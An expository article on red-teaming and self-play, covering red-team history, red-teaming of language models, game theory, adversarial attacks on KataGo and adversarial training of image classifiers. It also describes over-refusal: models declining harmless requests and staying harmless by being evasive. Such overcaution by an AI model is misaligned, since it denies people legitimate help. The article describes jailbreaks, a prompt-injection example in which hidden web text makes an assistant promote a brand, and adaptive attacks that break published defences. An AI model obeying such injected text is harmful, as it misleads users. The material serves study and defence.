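# Red-teaming and self-play as ways to improve AI systems and secure software

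## What red-teaming and self-play are, and the loop they share

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system, using people or machines, to find its failures before others do. Self-play trains an agent against itself, a past version of itself, or another agent that learns at the same time. Red-teaming developed in military planning and computer security, and self-play in programs for board games, but they share a cycle. An attacker tries to make a defender fail, a grader decides whether the attempt worked, the defender changes, and the attacker tries again. Security staff also call the attacking side red and the defending side blue.

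People now run this cycle on both language models and ordinary software. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and it powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models can also work as agents, which use tools and take many steps without supervision. As agents, they search software for flaws and write fixes.

### Where the term comes from

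*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the use of red and blue to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

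Computer security took up the practice with groups nicknamed "tiger teams". In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) describe in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* how this made the users themselves a possible threat. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a conference in 1967 that the programs on such a machine "must be considered to be hostile". Tiger teams then tried to break into commercial systems, including some whose owners had supposedly added security controls, and by October 1972 no known team had failed.

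*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which recorded this perfect score, objected that the method's results depended heavily on who was on the team, and that repairing the flaws a team had found gave no assurance that it had found them all. If a team failed to break in, one could conclude only that "the security state of the system is unknown". Red-team results for AI systems have the same problem. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but how much a failed attack shows about security depends on the attacker's skill.

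Red-teaming reached language models in stages. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) describes people trying to get offensive messages past a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The researchers retrained the classifier on the messages that got through and repeated the exercise. Those messages contained less swearing and more figures of speech, negation and references that required knowledge of the world. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a second language model as the attacker. Later that year, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published 38,961 attacks that crowdworkers had made on chat models at the AI company Anthropic.

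A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, described AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". That definition is broad, and when Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises on well-known chatbots, they found that the exercises differed in their goals, in who did the attacking and in what the organisers published. The public could see specific examples of what had gone wrong in only three of the six. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the term often concerns a model's security but increasingly includes provoking the model into undesired or incorrect answers. So readers learn little from hearing that a company red-teamed its model unless they also know who attacked it, with what access and for how long, and what the company changed afterwards.

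### One round of the loop

Before the first attack, someone has to write down a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. An attacker who can only type into a chat window is weaker than one who can read the model's internal numbers, and a defence that stops the weaker attacker may do nothing against the stronger one.

The attack can come from a person or a program. In the simplest set-up that Perez and colleagues tried, one language model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%, as offensive. That percentage is an attack success rate. People compute this rate either as the share of attempts that work or as the share of test cases on which at least one attempt works. An attacker who makes ten attempts at each of 100 test cases, and succeeds exactly once on 50 of them, has a rate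 of 5% per attempt and 50% per test case.

The grader is whatever decides who won. It may be a person, a model, a fixed rule, or a program that is run to see whether it crashes. Failures the grader misses stay in the system, and false alarms lead the defender to repair things that work. Perez and colleagues suggest having people or other classifiers check an unreliable classifier's hits. An attacker can also win by fooling the grader without beating the defender, so Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked their attacks by hand in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

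The next step is to fix the failure. For a language model, this might mean deleting some of the training text, rewriting the standing instructions, blocking certain phrases, or training the model further on the cases it got wrong. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and then verify that the fix has caused no new problem. They argue that red-teaming without these steps is only for show. The check for new problems matters because the easiest way to prevent failures is to make the system less useful. Ganguli and colleagues found that the hardest models to attack were those that generated sixteen replies to each message and kept the ones a scoring model rated least harmful. These models tended to stay harmless by being evasive. Refusing harmless requests because they resemble attacks is usually called over-refusal.

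The attacker then goes again, and should not merely replay the old attacks, because blocking those shows only that the defender can block a fixed list. An adaptive attack, which somebody designs or optimises against the particular defence, is a harder test. Nasr and colleagues ran such attacks on twelve published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

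### What an attack looks like

Attacks on language models differ mainly in whose wishes they override. In a jailbreak, users get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a customer might use a make-believe game to get a bookshop's chatbot to reveal how a novel ends, which its developer trained it never to do. In a prompt injection, the text that misleads the model comes from someone other than its rightful users. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarise a recipe from the web, and the summary might praise a certain brand of flour because a hidden line on the page told AI systems to do so. The user did nothing wrong and may never notice. Over-refusal is when a model declines a harmless request, as the bookshop's chatbot would if it refused to say when the summer sale ends.

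In software security, a vulnerability is a flaw that someone can abuse, an exploit is an input or program that abuses it, and a patch is a code change meant to remove it. Suppose an online shop's vulnerability is that it doesn't check that the quantity in an order is positive. The exploit is an order for minus one mug, which makes the shop owe the customer money. The patch is a line of code that rejects any quantity below one. If the programmer adds that line to the order form but forgets the page where customers edit their orders, the original exploit will fail, and the flaw will remain on the editing page. Only another round of attack is likely to reveal it. A patch must also let legitimate orders through, so rejecting every order for mugs would not be an acceptable fix.

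### Measuring, collecting and training

Teams run the loop for different purposes, and a design that serves one can spoil another.

To measure a system, a team keeps it unchanged and counts its failures. Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers attack models of three sizes and four kinds. They assigned the models at random and did not tell the workers which one they faced. One kind had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies of the sort people prefer. Those models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds showed no trend with size. Another kind began each conversation with examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. These examples made no significant difference against live attackers, although the same company's earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested that they worked well. Random assignment makes these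 comparisons fairly trustworthy, more so than the absolute level of failure, which would change with better attackers.

The same exercise also produced training data. At each turn the workers saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a model that scores replies for harmlessness, and those scores then guided the RLHF training. Training a model on inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail is called adversarial training. For this purpose a team wants many different attacks, which need not be typical. But once an attack has been used in training, the team can no longer use it to test how the model handles attacks it has not seen.

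Finally, the attacker and defender can learn together. Perez and colleagues proposed this in 2022, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did it in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, using a single language model that plays both roles in turn. This training produces a better defender but doesn't measure the improvement, because a drop in successful attacks could mean that the defender improved or that the attacker got worse. Telling these apart requires an attacker from outside the loop.

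### The contest as a game

The standard mathematical model for this kind of contest is the two-player zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. For example, a defender has one guard for a building with two doors, A and B. The guard watches one door, and a burglar picks one to try. The defender loses 3 if the burglar breaks in through door A unguarded, 1 if through door B unguarded, and nothing if the burglar tries the guarded door.

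| Defender's loss | Attacker tries A | Attacker tries B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards A | 0 | 1 |
| Defender guards B | 3 | 0 |

No fixed choice is stable here. If the guard always watches A, the burglar goes to B. If the guard moves to B, the burglar switches to A, and the cycle repeats. The solution is a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses at random with set probabilities.

Suppose the defender guards A with probability *p* and B otherwise. An attack on A succeeds when the guard is at B, so its expected loss to the defender is 3(1 − *p*), and the expected loss from an attack on B is *p*. An attacker who knows *p* will pick the target with the larger expected loss, so the defender wants to minimize the larger of the two. Raising *p* lowers the first and raises the second, so the best choice makes them equal. Solving 3(1 − *p*) = *p* gives *p* = 0.75 and an expected loss of 0.75.

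The attacker can reason in the same way. If the attacker tries A with probability *q*, a defender at A loses 1 − *q* on average and a defender at B loses 3*q*. These losses are equal at *q* = 0.25, where the expected loss is again 0.75. This is the minimax value of the game, the smallest expected loss the defender can guarantee and also the largest the attacker can guarantee. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees are equal in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices, if the players can randomise.

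The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If the guard is at A three quarters of the time, a burglar who always tries A gets in one time in four and takes 3, an average of 0.75. A burglar who always tries B gets in three times in four and takes 1, which also averages 0.75, so no mixture of the two does better. If the burglar tries A one time in four, a defender who always guards A loses 1 three times in four, and a defender who always guards B loses 3 one time in four, so the average loss is 0.75 either way.

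The example also shows why a success rate alone can mislead. At equilibrium the burglar gets in 62.5% of the time, mostly through the less valuable door. If the defender split the guard's time evenly, the burglar would get in only 50% of the time but would choose A every time, and the expected loss would double to 1.5.

Liu and colleagues write the contest between two language models as a zero-sum game. A scoring model rates each prompt and reply between −1 and 1, and the defender tries to maximise the expected score while the attacker tries to minimise it. This form fits red-teaming inside an organisation less well, because both teams work for the same employer. The Defense Science Board insists in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review for the US Department of Defense, that red against blue is "not a win or lose game", because blue should end up with sharper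 skills or a sounder plan. "Zero-sum" better describes the attack that the red team simulates, though only roughly, because a thief seldom gains exactly what the victim loses.

### Learning from reward

With two doors, anyone can solve for *p* on paper. When the attacker's options are all the prompts a person could write, both sides have to find their strategies by trial, usually through reinforcement learning. The learner has a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that brought more reward more likely. Nobody has to show it the right action. For a language model the action is the text it writes, and for an attacking model the reward can be the grader's verdict on the reply it provoked. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacker this way, its most aggressive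 version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, against 3.7% without training. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had settled on variants of one question about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. This narrowing to a few similar attacks is called strategy collapse, and it leaves a defender with little more to learn. If the target never changes, the same question keeps earning reward, so training doesn't push the attacker to try others. If the target learns to handle that question, the reward disappears and other attacks become worth trying, which is much of the case for letting the opponent learn too.

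## Self-play in games: what it achieved and what it needs

Board game programs have trained against copies of themselves since the 1950s, and some now play far better than any human. Games have exact scores, so researchers can measure how well this training works and where it leaves a program weak.

### From checkers to Go

In 1959 Samuel, at IBM, described a checkers program that learned from games between two players, Alpha and Beta. Both judged a position by a weighted sum of measurements of the board, such as which side had more pieces. Alpha adjusted its weights as it played, while Beta kept its weights fixed until Alpha beat it, then copied Alpha's. Alpha won 16 of the first 28 games and lost 12, and it learned erratically, partly because its opponent's bad moves misled it. Samuel then made several changes, including a rule that Beta could copy Alpha's weights only after Alpha had won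 a majority of games, so that a lucky win could not pass on bad weights. In the first 28 games of the next series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Beta upgraded less often in the second series, partly through a programming error, and an opponent that improves more slowly is easier to beat. Still, Samuel reported that a computer could learn to beat the person who had programmed it after eight to ten hours of play.

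Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, used a single neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, to choose the moves for both sides in backgammon. The network estimated who would win from any position. After each move, training shifted the estimate for the previous position towards the estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. Over many games, the results therefore came to influence the estimates for earlier and earlier positions. At first the network played randomly, and its games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 for human players. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from records of expert games.

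TD-Gammon played much better than Neurogammon once it was given Neurogammon's hand-designed measurements. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players in 1991. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost 1 point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. These are small samples for a game with dice, but changes in how experts play support the results. For some opening rolls, nearly all experts had made the same move for 30 years. They abandoned it after TD-Gammon's analysis favoured another move, which then did well in tournaments.

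Go took longer to master. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found good hand-written rules for judging Go positions. The program AlphaGo initially learned from databases of games, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play. AlphaZero then used one design to surpass the strongest programs in chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs in this family train. The network produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, a search uses both outputs to explore possible continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training shifts the network's first guess towards the search's choice, and its estimate of winning towards the game's result. The improved network then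 makes the next search stronger. A good network also needs less searching. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it beat, examined 70 million.

### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Each version of a program can beat the one before it without the program getting any better overall. For example, version 1 of a rock-paper-scissors program might always play rock. Version 2, trained to beat it, always plays paper. Version 3 always plays scissors, and version 4 always plays rock again, which makes it identical to version 1.

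Brown (1949), in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, proposed a method, now called fictitious play, that avoids this trap. Each player keeps a record of everything the opponent has played and chooses the best reply to the whole record. In Brown's original version the players update in turn, as Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, but in the example below they update at the same time.

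In this example of rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and both players open with rock. In each later round, both play the move that would score highest against all the opponent's earlier moves, and they keep their current move if it ties for highest. The best reply to one rock is paper, so both play paper. Against one rock and one paper, paper would score 1, scissors 0 and rock −1, so both play paper again. Against one rock and two papers, paper and scissors would each score 1, so both stay with paper. Against one rock and three papers, scissors would score 2 and paper only 1, so both switch to scissors. They play scissors for six rounds, then rock for nine, paper for twelve, and so on.

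| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain per round from the best reply to this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.3 |
| 19 | 52.6% | 15.8% | 31.6% | 0.21 |
| 136 | 40.4% | 26.5% | 33.1% | 0.07 |
| 14,851 | 34.0% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 0.007 |

The players still cycle through the moves in the same order. But the record grows faster than the runs do, so each run moves the average less than the one before, and the average approaches the Nash equilibrium of playing each move one third of the time.

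A player who answered only the opponent's latest move would also use the three moves equally often in the long run, but only because the game is symmetric. If the guard and the burglar from the previous section each answer the other's last choice, they repeat a four-round cycle in which the guard spends half the time at door A. In equilibrium the guard spends three quarters of the time there, and under fictitious play the guard's average approaches that share.

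In *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, Robinson (1951) proved that fictitious play finds the value of every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. Her proof divides play into long stretches. If every move becomes a best reply at some point in a stretch, the running totals cannot end far out of balance. If some move never becomes a best reply, play in that stretch matches play in a smaller game without that move, for which the theorem already holds. In both cases the error per round shrinks towards zero.

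The error in fictitious play can shrink very slowly. In rock-paper-scissors it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always does at least this well. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono constructed a family of games in which it does worse, and checked the proof by computer (*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, 2026). In their game with 76 moves per player, halving the error eventually takes about 256 times as many rounds.

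Robinson's theorem also requires the game to be zero-sum. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a variant of rock-paper-scissors that Lloyd Shapley found in 1964, in which the payoffs do not cancel out and fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply when an attacker and a defender have separate rewards that do not cancel out.

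The theorem also concerns the average of all past play. The latest move remains predictable, so an opponent who knows the rule can win every round of the example above. The lecture notes *Approximating the Solution*, from the University of California, Los Angeles, warn against playing this way and give a game in which an opponent who exploits such a player earns twice the game's value. A team that trains a long series of versions and releases only the last one faces a similar risk.

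### Keeping old opponents and training new ones

Chess and poker have too many strategies to list, so nobody can look up the best reply. Reinforcement learning can find an approximate best reply if the learner plays many games against a fixed collection of opponents. Keeping past versions of the learner in that collection prevents the cycle in which version 4 returns to version 1's strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner that faces all three moves equally often gains nothing by returning to pure rock.

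DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used self-play to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) notes that the training included "Prioritized Fictitious Self Play", which picks past opponents more often if the learner still has trouble beating them. The training population, called a league, also included exploiters, agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others rather than to play well in general. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top rank for human players.

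Poker programs used a different method, based on regret, which is how much better another move would have scored than the one played. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a player who loses with rock against paper has a regret of 1 for not playing paper and 2 for not playing scissors. Regret matching adds up these regrets over all rounds and picks each move with probability proportional to its positive total. After this one round, it would pick paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game do this, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. The version for poker, counterfactual regret minimisation, keeps separate totals for each combination of cards and bets that a player can see.

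Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) write in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that methods of this kind were a major part of the poker program Libratus, which beat professional players. DeepStack combined these methods with neural networks. Wang and colleagues note that counterfactual regret minimisation has difficulty with games with very many possible situations, although related methods have worked in the board game Stratego, whose tree of possible games is far larger than Go's.

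Lanctot and colleagues put several of these ideas into one procedure, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It starts with one random policy for each player and then repeats four steps:

1. Play the stored policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of opponents, meaning a probability for each stored policy.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture.
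4. Add the new policy to the store.

The main design choice is how to weight the stored policies in the mixture. If the mixture contains only the newest policy, each new policy is a reply to the last one alone, and the procedure can cycle. Equal weights give fictitious play. Weights from the equilibrium of the table give an older algorithm called double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, a double oracle that starts with rock adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the table is now pure paper, and the best reply is scissors. Once all three moves are stored, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, and no reply beats it on average.

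Lanctot and colleagues object to both usual mixtures. Equal weights don't reflect how good the stored policies are. Play against the equilibrium mixture may never reach some parts of the game, so a policy trained against it learns nothing about them. Their compromise gives every stored policy at least a small probability. PSRO also takes a lot of computation, because each new entry requires a full training run and more games to fill in the table. That computation may be worthwhile for security. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that a single attacker-defender pair collapses onto one strategy, after which neither side learns more.

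### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, trained almost entirely on games against itself. Wang and colleagues tested it by training an attacker to beat it. The attacker could make only legal moves, and it could run copies of KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond but could not read the network's weights. The researchers kept KataGo fixed while the attacker trained, first against early, weak versions and then against stronger ones as its win rate rose.

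The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while a few of the attacker's stones still stood inside KataGo's territory. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, that territory did not count. After the researchers added a hand-written rule against early passing, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

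They then repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a more serious flaw. In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than the best humans, the attack won 95.7% of 1,052 games. Against the original KataGo with ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

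The attacker is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat, but people can learn its strategy. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. He could win even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other superhuman programs have the same flaw. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have used cyclic attacks to beat several more.

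### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that searched 32 steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. It still won by capturing a ring of stones, and it took 47% of 400 games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move.

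*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after more training and tried two others. In one, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the frozen attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. The other defence replaced the convolutional network that most Go programs use. Convolutional networks build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so they might misjudge large rings. The researchers trained a new program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

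| Defence | Attacker | Defender's search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | New non-cyclic attack | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
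| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed by the researchers' standard, which required that an attacker trained with little computation not win reliably and that the program not make blunders a human would avoid. Two of the defences did make attacks harder, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows. KataGo also learned to beat each attacker in the nine-round series, usually more than 95% of the time, and kept beating the older ones. But it failed against new variations on the ring that human players find no harder to handle. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defensive training, which limited how many different attacks KataGo could learn from.

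Even after these repairs, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses the KataGo attack as a leading example of a strong program with an exploitable weakness. It also presents MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which an agent plays badly, instead of training an attacker.

### Why strength against oneself does not carry over

A rating sums up a player's average results against past opponents. It works as a prediction if skill is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The cyclic attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the cyclic attacker, although some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve.

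Security depends on a different quantity, exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent can gain beyond the value of the game. The guard who watches each door half the time has an expected loss of 1.5, and the game's value is 0.75, so the guard's exploitability is the difference, 0.75. Nobody can calculate a Go program's exploitability, because nobody knows the best reply to its play. Training an attacker against a frozen copy of the program gives only a lower bound on its exploitability.

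Self-play can leave exploitability high because the learner sees only the positions that its own games produce. If both copies misjudge large rings, neither learns to attack one, and training never corrects the mistake. Tesauro warned in 1995 that in a game without dice, a program might explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on a "horrible strategy" that looks consistent when it plays itself. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of KataGo's weakness, mainly by elimination, since the transformer program had the same weakness, which ruled out convolutional networks as the explanation. Like Wang and colleagues, they suggest PSRO and other population methods as possible remedies, but neither group tested whether these would fix the flaw in Go.

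Robinson's theorem is consistent with all of this because it assumes exact best replies and applies to the average over all past play, whereas a Go program learns approximate replies and plays with a single network.

### Conditions that helped

The rules of a board game always determine the winner correctly. Samuel listed a definite goal as a requirement for his checkers experiments, but he also had to tell the program that having more pieces was good. He noted that if he had told it the opposite, it would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers. The early-passing attack on KataGo shows that even exact rules can reward the wrong thing, since the attacker won under the computer's rules without playing what most people would call good Go.

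Games were also easy to repeat. TD-Gammon could play 200,000 of them because simulating moves takes very little computation and a lost game harms nobody. Tesauro contrasted this with financial trading, where a learner may have only a fixed amount of past data. He recommended starting with problems that a computer can simulate almost completely.

The rules also stayed the same throughout training, and the players knew them. Samuel observed that many economically important problems lack such rules. The choice of moves was limited too, whereas an attacker writing to a chatbot can choose any text. A backgammon player has about 20 legal moves for a typical roll, and a chess player has 30 to 40. Go allows more, but an attacker can only place a stone or pass. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because of this limit, expecting it to be one of the easier settings in which to build a robust program.

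Backgammon's dice were a further advantage because they forced the program into positions it would not have chosen. For other games, developers have to add that variety themselves, and Tesauro suggested random starting positions or some randomness in the choice of moves. KataGo's developer used a targeted version of this by starting some games in the middle of a cyclic attack, but he could do so only after someone outside the training loop had found the attack.

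## Adversarial training of image classifiers and its lessons

With image classifiers, unlike with Go programs, a short calculation finds an attack on almost any input, so researchers could run the attack during training. The basic methods date from 2013 to 2018.

### Adversarial examples

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, usually three per pixel, and returns a label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that altering a picture too slightly for a person to see could make a network change its label, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Other networks often mislabelled the same altered pictures, even when they had been trained on different pictures. An attacker can therefore develop adversarial examples on one network and use them against another.

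*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that this happens because neural networks behave much like linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. In the example below, a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". The attacker may change each input by at most 0.1, a limit usually written *ε* (epsilon).

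| Weight | Original input | Product | Changed input | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| −2 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0.7 | −1.4 |
| Score | | 0.4 (cat) | | −0.4 (dog) |

To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by *ε* times the absolute value of the weight, so the total drop is *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8. This is enough to change the classification from cat to dog. Random changes of the same size rarely do this. Of the 16 ways to move each input up or down by 0.1, only two make the score negative.

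An attacker can change the score more when the classifier has more inputs. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, contains 3,072 numbers. If the weights had the same average size as in the example, changing each number by 0.001 could move the score by about 6. Goodfellow and colleagues tried such an attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

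Because a neural network has no single list of weights to read off, an attacker can use its gradient instead. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is, changes with each input. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by a fixed amount *ε* in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and altered digits, and its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left that error rate at 86% or more.

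### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's aim as a single formula:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the network's weights, *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label and *L* for the loss. *δ* is the attacker's change to the picture, and *S* is the set of changes that the threat model allows. For CIFAR-10, *S* usually lets the attacker change each color value in the picture by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. E means the average over all pictures. The inner part of the formula is the loss under the worst allowed change to each picture, and the outer part is the minimization of the average of these losses over the weights. The attacker moves second and knows the weights, so it can tailor each change to them.

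Training approximates this with a loop:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and add a small random change to each.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss for every number in each picture.
3. Move every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a number has gone past the limit, pull it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10.
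5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, using their original labels.
6. Start again with a new batch and attack the updated network.

Steps 1 to 4 are the inner attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), and step 5 is the outer update. The update treats the attack as fixed, although a change in the weights would also change the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because it shows that a step that lowers the loss on the exact worst-case picture also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. But the loss under attack fell steadily during training. When the researchers restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several pictures, the final losses were very similar. This suggests but does not prove that attacks of this type seldom miss an alteration with a much higher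 loss.

Adversarial training reduced the network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network still labelled 45.8% of pictures correctly. Network size also mattered, as small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every picture the same label.

### Generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) use a similar game to make realistic images. A generator, *G*, turns random numbers *z* into images, and a discriminator, *D*, estimates the probability that an image is real. In *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016), the game's score is the average of log *D*(*x*) over real images *x* plus the average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) over generated ones. The discriminator tries to raise this score, and the generator tries to lower it. With natural logarithms,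 the score is −0.21 if the discriminator gives every real image 0.9 and every generated one 0.1, and −1.39 if it gives every image 0.5. In theory, the game reaches equilibrium when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator always answers 0.5.

Training neural networks is not guaranteed to reach this point, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Early in training, the discriminator confidently rejects everything the generator makes, which gives the generator little to learn from. Developers therefore often train the generator to maximise log *D*(*G*(*z*)) instead, which means the game is no longer zero-sum.

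In Mądry and colleagues' method, only the classifier learns. The attacker is a fixed procedure that starts over on each picture and can change it only slightly. In a GAN, the generator and the discriminator both learn, and the generator may produce any image. Developers usually keep the generator after training rather than the discriminator.

### What robustness costs

Adversarial training takes far more computation than ordinary training, because every update to the weights needs a new attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that an update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

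Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test set and the type of attack. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the same one. With exact matches only, the average loss ranged from 4 to 14 points.

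Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that some of this loss can be unavoidable. In their artificial data, one input matches the correct label 95% of the time, and small changes cannot reverse it. Many other inputs are each only weakly related to the label, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker can reverse that average by shifting each weak input slightly, as in the cat and dog example. A classifier that uses only the reliable input scores 95% with or without an attack, while any classifier that scores at least 99% on unaltered data scores at most 19% under attack. Real pictures are more complicated, and they found that adversarial training could even raise ordinary accuracy when training data were scarce.

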